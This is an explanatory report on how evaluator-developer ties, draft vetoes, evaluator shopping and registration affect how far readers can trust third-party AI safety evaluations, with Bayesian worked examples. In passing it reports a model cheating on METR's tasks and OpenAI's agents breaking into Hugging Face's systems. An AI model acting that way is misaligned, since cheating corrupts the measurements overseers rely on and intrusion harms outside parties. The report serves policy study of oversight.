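# Disclosure and independence rules for AI evaluations, and their effect on credibility

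## What involvement in an evaluation means and how it is misread

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system, or an examination of how the company that builds the system (the developer) handles its risks. Developers test their own systems, and outside bodies (evaluators) increasingly test them too. Hardly any evaluator can evaluate an unreleased system unless the developer provides access. The developer may also choose the evaluator, pay for the work and read the report before the public does. Involvement is any such link that could affect the result or how people interpret it.

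Developers usually publish a system card for each major model, reporting the model's tests and risks. If a card describes its model as "tested before release by an outside evaluator", readers cannot tell from that phrase what the evaluator looked for, how long it had, what it found or whether anyone at the developer had to act on the finding. A hospital manager who is buying software would therefore be mistaken to take the phrase as approval, on the assumption that a model released after outside testing must have passed. The developer's role in arranging the test does not make the result wrong either, so a journalist who learns of that role should not dismiss the test as publicity for that reason alone.

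### Who evaluates frontier AI, and who reads the results

A developer's own staff are the first to test its frontier AI systems, the most capable of their time. Private evaluators from outside the company also test them. Most of these are nonprofits and many are small, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Among the best known are METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and Transluce. Government institutes also run tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines some models before release. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts ten institutes in an international network that has published three joint testing exercises. Still, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, acknowledges that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely.

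NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that an evaluator typically gives the model questions or staged situations and analyses its responses, though some evaluations examine a company's safety procedures instead. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an outsider may check the developer's own tests, study the same question using different methods, or provide expertise that the developer lacks. Providing expertise is more about helping to build a test than checking a safety claim, but the term "outside evaluator" covers all of this work.

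Here, a reader is anyone who bases a decision partly on an evaluation. Developers use results to decide whether to release a model, delay it or add protections such as refusals of dangerous requests. Governments use them to prepare for new risks. Customers and investors also have an interest in the results, especially as developers are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock-market listings, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Official demand is growing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that both the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a profile from NIST, the US standards agency, call for independent external assessors under specified conditions. No law yet requires such evaluations, NPR reports. In September 2026 six large American technology companies made a voluntary pledge at the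 White House to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Much of the pledge's effect depends on what "independent" means.

### Approval and dismissal in practice

The hospital manager's mistake has a real precedent. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 said that the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR, had early access to the model. Enough people took this for an audit that METR published a correction: "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude." The work was an informal pilot under a non-disclosure agreement. The evaluators had no right to report their findings outside the company, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform the release decision. They could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks), and they never had the final version, which was better at solving problems. The system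 card itself listed most of the limits on access and said that a reliable judgement would need further experiments.

Even a perfectly independent test should not be read as approval. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the science is too young for evaluations to certify a system as safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test.

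Readers who ignore every test that a developer arranged would miss findings that the developer is unlikely to welcome. They do have some reason for distrust. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". But in June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that reported unfavorable results, even though OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve it (METR, 2026). METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated on the same setup. The cheating also undermined the main measurement, an estimate of how long a task, in human working time, the model can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR called none of its figures robust.

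A finding that favours the developer needs more care than an unwelcome one reached on the same terms. But reviewers can get some evidence only if the developer cooperates. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The review drew on material that an outsider with no connection to Anthropic would not have had: a version of the report with five passages that the public version lacks, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

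### The forms that involvement takes

People tend to look for financial ties first, and with reason. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many evaluators are small enough to depend on the companies they assess. The paper cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it and ignored signs of fraud. An evaluator that fears losing its next contract may likewise soften a finding. But a firm with many clients and a fixed fee might write the same report it would have written unpaid, and the payment would then change only how readers see the report.

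Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer's involvement in an evaluation affected the result. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed did not know this. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the disclosure came only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Having the solutions could have raised o3's score. Even if it did not, the late disclosure gave people a reason to doubt the score.

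Evaluators can also receive benefits other than cash from AI companies. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies but uses large amounts of free model access from them. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that such benefits, together with its work on unreleased models, create an incentive for "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Other business ties count too. The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic has named as an evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

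A developer's choice of evaluator can shift a result without anyone behaving badly. If five honest evaluators use different methods and some find more problems than others, the developer need only hire the one that usually finds the fewest. The developer can also decide not to have an outside test at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's promise to work with third parties "if we deem that a deployment warrants" it. But so few groups are qualified that a neutral official might well have picked the same evaluator, in which case the developer's choice looks bad but doesn't affect the result.

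Access limits what an evaluator can find. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before the model's release. It got four, and it had already narrowed its assessment to fit the limited time, according to its disclosure as reported by NPR. According to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum conditions in outside evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

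Generous access removes that problem but leaves the evaluator hoping for more next time. Researchers who depend on a company's resources may also avoid findings that would put those resources at risk, a concern Adan and colleagues take from earlier work on industry influence. But needing access is weak evidence that an evaluator has given in to this pressure. Of the 22 evaluations and reviews in METR's *Featured Research*, 19 are labeled "Partnership". The three labeled "No company involvement" all concern models from two Chinese families, DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. METR could not have evaluated an unreleased model without the company's involvement.

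A narrow scope can also mislead readers, especially when they take the answer to a small question for the answer to a large one. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Many of the key events fell in that week, so the limit may have been a sensible way to get a report out, but it left OpenAI as the only source for what happened before and after.

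Developers also ask to see drafts, which lets them correct errors, protect secrets or press for kinder wording. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot study of AI agents inside four developers, METR sent the companies a draft one week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Such edits may well improve a report, but a reader told only that "the companies saw a draft" can't tell that the changes were of this kind.

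Individual evaluators can also have a stake in the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on frontier AI hold shares in frontier companies, and an evaluator's employee may hope for a job at the company under examination. A former employee of that company who still holds shares has a reason to prefer a favorable result, but one who has sold them may not, and may know better than anyone where to look. This is partly why *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) treats a ban on everyone with past ties as impractical and undesirable.

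Rules on conflicts of interest mostly don't cover friendship, which is harder to measure than money. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, is an exception. It asks staff who investigate grants to declare close friends, romantic partners, former employers and mentors wherever these overlap with their grantmaking. In AI evaluation, an evaluator may give a friend at the developer the benefit of the doubt. A shared outlook may have a larger effect by determining which dangers seem worth testing for at all, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns of "ideological capture" as well as capture by industry. But people who share a social circle also disagree, sometimes strongly, so a photograph of an evaluator at a developer's party is poor evidence about a test result.

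These ties tend to occur together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* summarises earlier studies of auditing, which found many "external" assessments in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and might be able to veto publication of bad results.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditing distinguishes a tie that biases a result from one that only looks bad. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires auditors to be independent of their clients both in fact and in appearance. The SEC's *Final Rule* of 2000 describes independence in fact as a state of mind marked by objectivity and lack of bias. Because nobody can inspect an auditor's mind, the rule adds an external test, which an auditor fails if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would judge the auditor incapable of impartiality. Appearance matters, according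 to the SEC (2020), because investors who do not perceive an auditor as independent will have less confidence in the auditor's report and in the accounts.

Defining independence as a state of mind is too narrow for AI evaluations, because an unbiased evaluator can still produce a misleading result if it has only four days and an early version of the model. Adan and colleagues therefore use a broader definition, in which evaluators must be able to use their own judgement about methods and findings, and to communicate those findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing resources. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue their work over time. An evaluation is independent in fact when the developer's involvement does not distort what the evaluator tests, concludes or publishes. It is independent in appearance when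 a reasonable reader who knew every relevant tie would expect no such distortion. Under the SEC's test, it is not enough that an evaluation seems independent to a reader who doesn't know about the ties.

METR's 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the difference between being independent and appearing independent. The agreement for the evaluation gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. METR says there was an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that the review did not change the report's conclusions or tone. If so, the review left the report's judgement independent in fact, but OpenAI's legal right meant it could not look independent. METR itself warned readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

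A month earlier, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had appeared on more independent terms, since none of the four developers had the right to approve it. The lack of an approval right did not remove the pressure on METR, which acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its choices. It let any participant withdraw silently, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that they are wrong.

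A reform can make an evaluator look more independent without making it more independent, or the reverse. If a developer gives up a veto that it never used and that no evaluator feared, the evaluator looks more independent, but the content of its reports doesn't change. If the developer privately guarantees an evaluator access next year whatever this year's findings, the evaluator becomes more independent, but readers who don't know about the guarantee have no more reason to believe the report than before.

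Credibility is how far readers believe a result, and it is deserved when their belief matches the result's actual reliability. Trust need not match reliability, as the hospital manager had plenty of trust but no grounds for it, and the journalist may have disbelieved a sound test. A reform that makes people trust evaluations more is therefore not necessarily a success, and if the evaluations are weak, it makes things worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives a reason to expect trust and quality to go together, which is that auditors' reputations rest almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their assessments. That works only if readers can eventually find out which assessments were good, and at present they often cannot. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now".

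### Telling readers about the relationship, or changing it

Some reforms give readers information about the relationship between evaluator and developer, through disclosure of payments and other ties and limits on what anyone may claim a review shows. METR's "Partnership" labels are a small example, and SecureBio's statement about its four days is a fuller one. Other reforms change the relationship itself, through rules on who may evaluate, funding that does not come from the developer, or the evaluator's control over its own report. Examples include METR's refusal of donations from employees of frontier AI companies and the principle in *Frontier AI Auditing* that payment should not depend on the result.

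Disclosing information can help only if readers notice it and adjust their belief by roughly the right amount, and it does not reduce the developer's power. Telling SecureBio's readers how short the test had been did not make it longer. Changing the relationship between evaluator and developer addresses the cause, which makes it harder to achieve. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* observes that the company's side controls the terms whether the company invites an evaluator or pays for one. Somebody must therefore persuade or compel the company to give up some of that control. Readers also have to know about the change, because someone who does not know that METR takes no money from developers will discount its reports as if it did.

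## How much a favourable report should count

Readers can use probability theory to work out how far they should adjust their beliefs when they learn of a tie between evaluator and developer. It also gives a standard for judging safeguards, which are rules that protect an evaluation's independence or help people interpret it correctly. A safeguard works if it brings readers' beliefs closer to what the evidence supports or makes the evidence stronger.

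### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds. A reader who sees a 70% chance that a developer's safety claim is sound has odds of 0.70 to 0.30, or about 2.3 to 1. The reader multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is sound, divided by its probability if the claim is unsound:

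odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 means the report was equally likely either way, so it should not change the reader's opinion of the system. A test that every system passes has a ratio of 1, however carefully the evaluator runs it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) similarly defines good news as evidence that becomes more likely as true quality rises.

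Suppose, using invented numbers, that 700 of 1,000 claims are sound, and that an independent evaluator reports favourably on 90% of the sound claims and 30% of the unsound ones. It would approve 630 sound claims and 90 unsound ones, so 87.5% of its favourable reports would be right, and a reader who sees one should raise their confidence in the claim from 70% to 87.5%. Now suppose that a dependent evaluator, which has some reason to please the developer, reports favourably on 95% of the sound claims and 70% of the unsound ones. It would approve 665 sound claims and 210 unsound ones, so its favourable report should raise the reader's confidence only to 76%.

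| Evaluator | Favourable if sound | Favourable if unsound | Likelihood ratio of a favourable report | Belief after a favourable report | Belief after an unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| Dependent | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 0.76 | 0.28 |

The dependent evaluator is slightly better at recognising sound claims, but its approval is weaker evidence because it also approves most of the unsound ones.

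Readers may start with different beliefs. A regulator who gave the same claim only a 30% chance should raise that to 56% after the independent evaluator's favourable report and to 37% after the dependent one's. Two people can therefore read the same report correctly and still disagree about the system, because misreading a report means applying the wrong ratio to it, not starting with a different belief.

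### What each misreading costs

A reader who mistakes the dependent evaluator for an independent one puts the probability that an approved claim is sound at 0.875, when it should be 0.76. This reader expects one approved claim in eight to be unsound, but almost one in four is. A reader who dismisses the independent evaluator's report, perhaps because the developer arranged the test, leaves the probability at 0.70 when it should be 0.875.

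Which mistake is worse depends on the decision, so making readers more suspicious is not automatically the cautious policy. A hospital manager might buy software only if the safety claim is at least 80% likely to be sound. That threshold makes sense if the loss from relying on an unsound claim is four times the gain from relying on a sound one. In units of that gain, buying on the dependent evaluator's report loses 0.20 per purchase on average, while refusing to buy after the independent evaluator's report gives up 0.375, so refusing is the worse mistake. At a threshold of 85% the order reverses, with an average loss of 0.60 from buying wrongly and 0.17 from refusing wrongly. A manager with a threshold of 65% would buy anyway and loses nothing from either mistake.

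### Bad news from a dependent evaluator

Readers should not discount unfavourable reports in the same way, because an evaluator with a reason to please seldom finds fault without cause. The dependent evaluator would criticise only 35 of the 700 sound claims, against 90 of the 300 unsound ones, so its criticism should lower a reader's belief that a claim is sound to 0.28. Criticism from the independent evaluator would lower it to 0.25, which is nearly the same. The requirement that OpenAI approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, did not make the report's unfavourable findings less credible.

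Unfavourable reports are rarer from the dependent evaluator, which would expose only 90 of the 300 unsound claims, compared with 210 for the independent one. This analysis assumes that the tie pushes the evaluator towards approval. If an evaluator held shares in a competitor, readers would need to discount its criticism and could take its praise almost at face value.

### Shopping for a favourable report

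In the example so far, each developer hired one evaluator and published whatever the evaluator found. But developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as Adan and colleagues note, so a developer could try several evaluators and publish only the report it likes.

Suppose a developer may try three evaluators, each as independent and accurate as the one above, and publish one favourable report. If the claim is sound, the chance that at least one of them reports favourably is 1 − 0.1³, or 0.999. If it is unsound, the chance is 1 − 0.7³, or 0.657. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.5, and a reader's belief in the claim should reach only about 0.78. Although no evaluator has slanted its findings, the published report is only slightly stronger evidence than the dependent evaluator's. If the other two reports were unfavourable, a reader who saw all three should give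 the claim a probability of only 0.125.

Shopping also hurts developers who don't do it. A developer that hired one evaluator and got a favourable report cannot easily prove that it tried no others, so a careful reader may settle on a probability of 0.78 when 0.875 would be right. The calculation assumes that the three evaluators make their mistakes independently. If they used the same methods and had the same blind spots, they would usually agree, so the developer would gain less by shopping and the right probability would lie between 0.78 and 0.875. The same problem arises when bond issuers can choose among credit rating agencies.

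Besides choosing among evaluators, developers can choose among models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, where a developer could test several variants privately and publish only the one with the best score. In a simulation of variants whose scores averaged 1200, testing 20 of them privately raised the best score by about 50 points. This could let a developer with a weaker family of models overtake a rival that submitted only one model. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats such selection as normal reporting behaviour. In its simulated market, a developer's published score on a benchmark is always its best so far.

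Drug trials offer unusually clear evidence of how much selection matters, because companies with opposing interests have tested the same drugs against each other. Wyeth was the sole funder of fourteen trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor was more effective in twelve. Under other funding, it did better in one trial out of three. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) extended this comparison to antidepressants and antipsychotics generally. A drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial than when it was compared with the same drugs without that sponsorship.

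Looking for the cause, Oostrom found that the sponsored trials did not differ much from the others in length, dosage or patients, and adjusting for those features barely changed the gap. Adding unpublished trials shrank it, and publication bias explained most of it. Sponsors may also have shaped trials in ways that the data did not capture. Sponsors of AI evaluations may have more room to do this, since the trials Oostrom studied were all double-blind and used standard measures of success.

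### A veto, and what silence then means

A developer might hire one independent evaluator but keep the right to block its report. The developer has no reason to block a favourable report, so one still appears for 90% of sound claims and 30% of unsound ones. The likelihood ratio of a favourable report is still 3, and belief in the claim should still rise to 0.875. This holds only if the veto doesn't change what the evaluator writes. If the evaluator softens its drafts to get them published, readers should treat its reports as those of a dependent evaluator.

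The veto keeps unfavourable reports from readers, who can only infer them from the absence of a report. A reader who knows that a review took place, and that the developer blocks unfavourable reports, should treat a missing report as unfavourable and lower their confidence in the developer's claim from 0.70 to 0.25. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that a review took place should lower it only to about 0.60, assuming that developers with sound and unsound claims are equally likely to commission one. A reader who has never considered whether there was a review stays at 0.70. A developer with an unfavourable report therefore benefits when readers don't know that it commissioned a review.

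### Why silence should count as bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considers a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller, unlike the buyer, knows how many are inside, and cannot lie but can be vague or say nothing. If the seller says nothing, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". Likewise, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller can therefore do no better than to state the true number, even when it is low.

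This process is called unravelling. The sellers with the best products disclose first, which lowers buyers' opinion of those who stay silent. The best of the remaining sellers then have a reason to disclose, and this repeats until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing.

Milgrom proves the same result for a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but may not misstate them. The salesman never has to accept a worse impression than the full facts would create, because he can always reveal them. If he sometimes created a better impression, buyers would overestimate his products on average, and rational buyers who understand his motives do not do that. The impression must therefore match the facts every time. Milgrom calls the buyers' attitude "extreme skepticism".

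Grossman asked what a duty to disclose adds to a ban on lying, and in his model it adds nothing. If AI evaluations worked the same way, developers with good reports would publish them and readers would assume the worst about the rest, so a ban on false statements would be enough without a rule requiring publication.

### Where the theory fails for AI evaluations

In Grossman's model, buyers can see the box and know that the seller has counted the apples. In Milgrom's, they can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Readers of a system card usually have neither advantage. They may not know that a particular test exists, let alone whether the developer ran it or hired someone to run it.

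That gap is enough to stop the unravelling. A common result in earlier models, according to the survey in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), is that unravelling fails when buyers are unsure how much evidence the seller has and the seller cannot prove that there is no more. In the simplest case, which *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces to work by Dye in 1985, buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller is withholding evidence or has none. A developer that withheld a bad report looks the same as one that never commissioned a review.

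Inconclusive tests can also help sellers hide bad results. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces good results and says nothing about bad ones, and buyers cannot tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. They therefore think somewhat better of a poor product than they should. AI tests can be inconclusive too, as METR's time estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were.

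Developers may also have good reasons to withhold a report, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping dangerous details from the public. But silence is still suspicious when disclosure would be only a small burden. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), unravelling breaks down only if the burden is so great that some sellers would do worse by disclosing than by admitting to the worst possible result without that burden. A one-paragraph summary is easy to publish, so silence about a routine test should still count against the developer, but silence about the details of a test on biological weapons should count for much less.

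Milgrom analyses a sale in which the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, and finds that the salesman shows the most favourable ones. The buyer should then assume that every other fact is no better than the worst one shown. Similarly, if a system card describes four outside tests, a reader who knows that others were run could assume that their results were no better than the worst of the four.

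Finally, the theory assumes that readers draw the right inference from what a report leaves out. Grossman's buyers need no experience with the seller, but they need to ask why he is being vague. A hospital manager may not notice that a system card mentions no outside test of cybersecurity, and only experiments on real readers can establish how common that is.

### What disclosure, independence and registration each change

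Disclosure lets readers apply the right ratio to each report. Suppose that half of all evaluators are independent and half dependent, and that readers cannot tell which is which. After any favourable report, they should believe the claim with a probability of about 0.81. If evaluators disclose their ties, readers can lower that to 0.76 for a dependent evaluator and raise it to 0.875 for an independent one. Disclosure doesn't make the reports more accurate, but readers less often trust them too much or too little, and independent evaluators get credit they had been losing.

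Independence rules improve the ratio itself. In the example, making the dependent evaluator independent would raise the number of unsound claims it catches from 90 to 210 in every 300. But a rule that secures independence by cutting the evaluator off from the developer could undo this gain. An outsider with no ties to the developer might have so little access that it reports favourably on 80% of sound claims and 60% of unsound ones. Its favourable report should then raise belief to about 0.76, no higher than the dependent evaluator's would. Anyone proposing an independence rule therefore needs to consider how it would affect the evaluator's access.

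If developers had to register each engagement publicly before the evaluator began work, naming the evaluator and the system, readers would know how many reports to expect and could tell if any were missing. A developer that had hired three evaluators could no longer present one report as if it were the only one. Registration would also let a developer that had hired only one evaluator prove it, so its favourable report would count for the full 0.875.

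A voluntary register would probably not achieve this. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009), in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, model drug companies that choose whether to run a trial and whether to publish the result, and find that voluntary registers have no effect. In the example, if a review is unregistered and nobody suspects it exists, readers' belief rises to 0.875 when the report is favourable and stays at 0.70 when it is not, for an average of about 0.83. If the review is registered, their belief rises to 0.875 or falls to 0.25, and the average is exactly 0.70, where it started. A developer that wants readers to think well of it therefore has no reason to register.

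Compulsory registration removes that choice, but it will also lead some developers not to commission a review, because a review then costs money without, on average, raising confidence in their system. Dahm and colleagues find that drug companies facing a compulsory register would run trials only if the market rewarded very high perceived quality disproportionately. They think it does, because by one estimate the most successful tenth of new drugs accounted for 52% of the value of all new drugs. They therefore expect registration to deter only some trials. Nobody has shown that the market for AI systems rewards safety in the same way.

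Registration alone would also leave developers free to withhold results. Dahm and colleagues show that adding a voluntary database of results can be enough for readers to learn every outcome. Companies would post inconclusive trials to avoid looking as if they had failed, so readers could be confident that any registered trial without posted results had failed. If readers could already predict which companies run trials, the database would be enough by itself, and a compulsory register would only discourage testing. The argument for compulsory registration therefore depends on readers being unable to predict this, and most people reading about AI evaluations cannot.

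Medicine provides some evidence that registration works. Oostrom found that the advantage of sponsored drugs was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require registration in advance, though other transparency norms were changing at the same time. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, found that among trials companies had not registered in advance, there was a suspicious jump in the number of results just past the conventional threshold for statistical significance. UK regulations that came into force on 28 April 2026 require public registration of medicine trials, according to Sense about Science's *The AllTrials Campaign*. AI evaluation is at a much earlier stage. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists PREP-eval, a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance, as forthcoming.

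A legal duty to commission reviews would also deal with deterrence, because developers could no longer avoid a bad report by avoiding the review. Readers would know that a review was due, so they could draw a conclusion if the report was missing. Illinois' SB 315 comes close to this, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. It requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance with the law's own requirements. But a developer could still commission separate tests of its models and withhold the bad results.

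## What evaluators and developers are asked to disclose

Readers need to know how the developer was involved in an evaluation to judge how much to trust the report, and usually only the developer and the evaluator can tell them. A full disclosure would state who commissioned and paid for the evaluation, what other ties the evaluators have to the developer, who decided what to test, and which version of the model the evaluators could use and for how long. It would also state who read the draft and what the published report leaves out. Several organisations have written templates for these disclosures, but published reports often omit this information.

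### What readers can infer from each item

Readers who know who paid for an evaluation, and whether the fee depended on the result, can better judge whether to discount its praise or criticism, and by how much. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist that covers these points, as well as how the developer found the evaluator, what criteria it used to choose, and whether it had paid the same evaluator before. These details help readers judge whether the developer shopped for a lenient evaluator and whether the evaluator might be hoping for more work.

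Some firms that rank AI models also sell training data to the developers of those models. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2024) simulated two such firms, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of human staff. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a third model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two copies' responses to about 800 new questions. GPT-4o chose the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers 51% of the time, while Claude chose that copy 39% of the time.

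The gap arose even though neither simulated firm had given its client any inside information about the test. Human staff might show a larger or smaller bias, but the result still supports Bansal and Maini's proposal that such evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement". If the statement disclosed that the evaluator had also supplied the model's training data, readers would know to look for a second opinion.

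Readers need to know whether evaluators currently hold shares in the developer, separately from whether they used to work there, because a former employee may no longer have a stake in the result. Evaluators may not want to publish personal details, so Staufer and colleagues would let reports anonymise and combine information about evaluators' backgrounds. Shares could be disclosed the same way. Evaluators could write "Two of our six evaluators hold shares in the developer", which would protect their privacy, although readers couldn't tell whether one of the two had led the work.

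A report should state its scope so that readers can tell whether a risk it doesn't mention was tested. If a report on a new model does not mention cyberattacks, the evaluator may have tested for them and found nothing, or may not have tested for them at all. Readers also need to know who set the scope, because they have more reason to be suspicious if the developer ruled out cyberattack tests than if the evaluator skipped them for lack of expertise.

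Readers need to know which version of the model was tested to judge whether the result applies to the product they can buy. They also need to know whether safeguards, such as refusals of dangerous requests, were on during the test. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn about reports that give results only with safeguards on. Such results may make the model look less dangerous than it will be once users find ways around the safeguards.

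Limits on access and time matter most when an evaluator finds nothing. With black-box access, evaluators can only send the model prompts and read its responses, while white-box access lets them examine its internal workings. An evaluator that finds no dangerous behaviour in four days of black-box access may have missed it, but if it does find some, these limits are no reason to discount the finding. Under STREAM, developers also report how long they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, so readers can judge whether the results could have affected the decision to release the model.

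Knowing who reviewed the draft, and with what powers, helps readers interpret missing criticism. They can be fairly confident that the report contains the criticism the evaluator wanted to make if the developer could only point out factual errors, but not if the developer had to approve the text. The most useful disclosure covers both the developer's rights and the changes it obtained, because a developer may hold a veto without ever changing a word. Evaluators who withhold information should also say what kind of information it is and why they withheld it. For example, they might write "We removed two prompts that could help someone build a weapon" so that readers don't mistake the gap for a hidden failure.

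### How the main templates compare

Staufer and colleagues drew their checklist from 25 earlier papers and refined it in interviews with experts. Its six topics include who the evaluators are, what access and resources they had, and "integrity", which covers selection, conflicts of interest and pay. Developers could include the answers in a system card instead of publishing a separate document.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, try to avoid giving evaluators new forms to fill in, because evaluators have seldom adopted them. Their software collects information that is already public and attaches it to each result. It covers more than 5,800 models and about 100,000 results, and flags problems such as missing test settings. For the evaluator's ties, it relies mainly on one field, which labels the evaluator as first-party (the developer itself), third-party or collaborative.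 This label shows readers who produced a score and requires almost no effort from the evaluator, but it does not identify who paid. The software also cannot collect facts that nobody has published.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, has issued guidance for third-party evaluators who run automatically graded tests. According to its *Best Practice*, evaluators should record the tested model's version, provider and settings, and say whether its safeguards were on and why. The document does not cover payment, the choice of evaluator or the developer's review of drafts, perhaps because interpreting results is outside its scope. An evaluator could therefore follow all of it without disclosing that the developer had paid for the work.

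*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's federal innovation department (ISED), includes conflicts of interest in the minimum that every evaluator should report. Evaluators should disclose their relationship with the system's developer or deployer, so that readers can decide whether they need further independent testing. The guidance does not break that relationship down into payment, shares or review rights, so an evaluator could arguably comply with a sentence as vague as "we work with the developer".

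| Item | Audit Cards | Evaluation Cards | International network | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and payment | How the developer chose the evaluator, form of pay, past payments | No separate signal | Not covered | Only as part of the relationship |
| Other ties | Financial interests and relationships | One label: first-party, third-party or collaborative | Not covered | Relationship with developer or deployer |
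| Scope | What the evaluation covers and excludes | No separate signal | What the evaluation covers and excludes | Purpose and context of use |
| Model tested | Version, components and tools | Flags missing settings | Version, provider, settings and safeguards | Version and settings |
| Access and time | Both, in detail | No separate signal | Not covered | Not covered |
| Review of the draft | Reviewers, their ties and resulting changes | No separate signal | Not covered | Not covered |
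| Withheld material | What the public version omits | No separate signal | Not covered | What to withhold, and from whom |

Audit Cards come closest to full disclosure, but neither they nor the guidance from the network and ISED would require a report to include who decided the scope. Unlike the four templates, AEF-1 sets conditions for the evaluation itself as well as the report.

### What existing reports leave out

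Staufer and colleagues used their template to score 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025. They gave each report 0, 1 or 2 points per topic, based only on how thoroughly it described what had happened. A report that explained that nobody had reviewed it could therefore get full marks for review.

The average score was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity. Only three reports, all from developers, scored anything for integrity, and they mostly described contracts with people who took the tests for comparison with the model, not contracts with the evaluators. None of the seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes scored a point for integrity. One expert whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed attributed such gaps partly to lack of time and partly to a belief that technical details are enough to show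 an evaluation's quality.

These scores are now dated, and some recent disclosures are much fuller, such as METR's account of OpenAI's right to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. But evaluators were under little pressure to improve. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies. Eight required or recommended disclosure about integrity, and two about access and resources. The count of eight may be too high because it includes the EU. According to the paper's appendix, a draft of the EU's code of practice required checks for conflicts of interest but no statement about them in the developer's report to the regulator.

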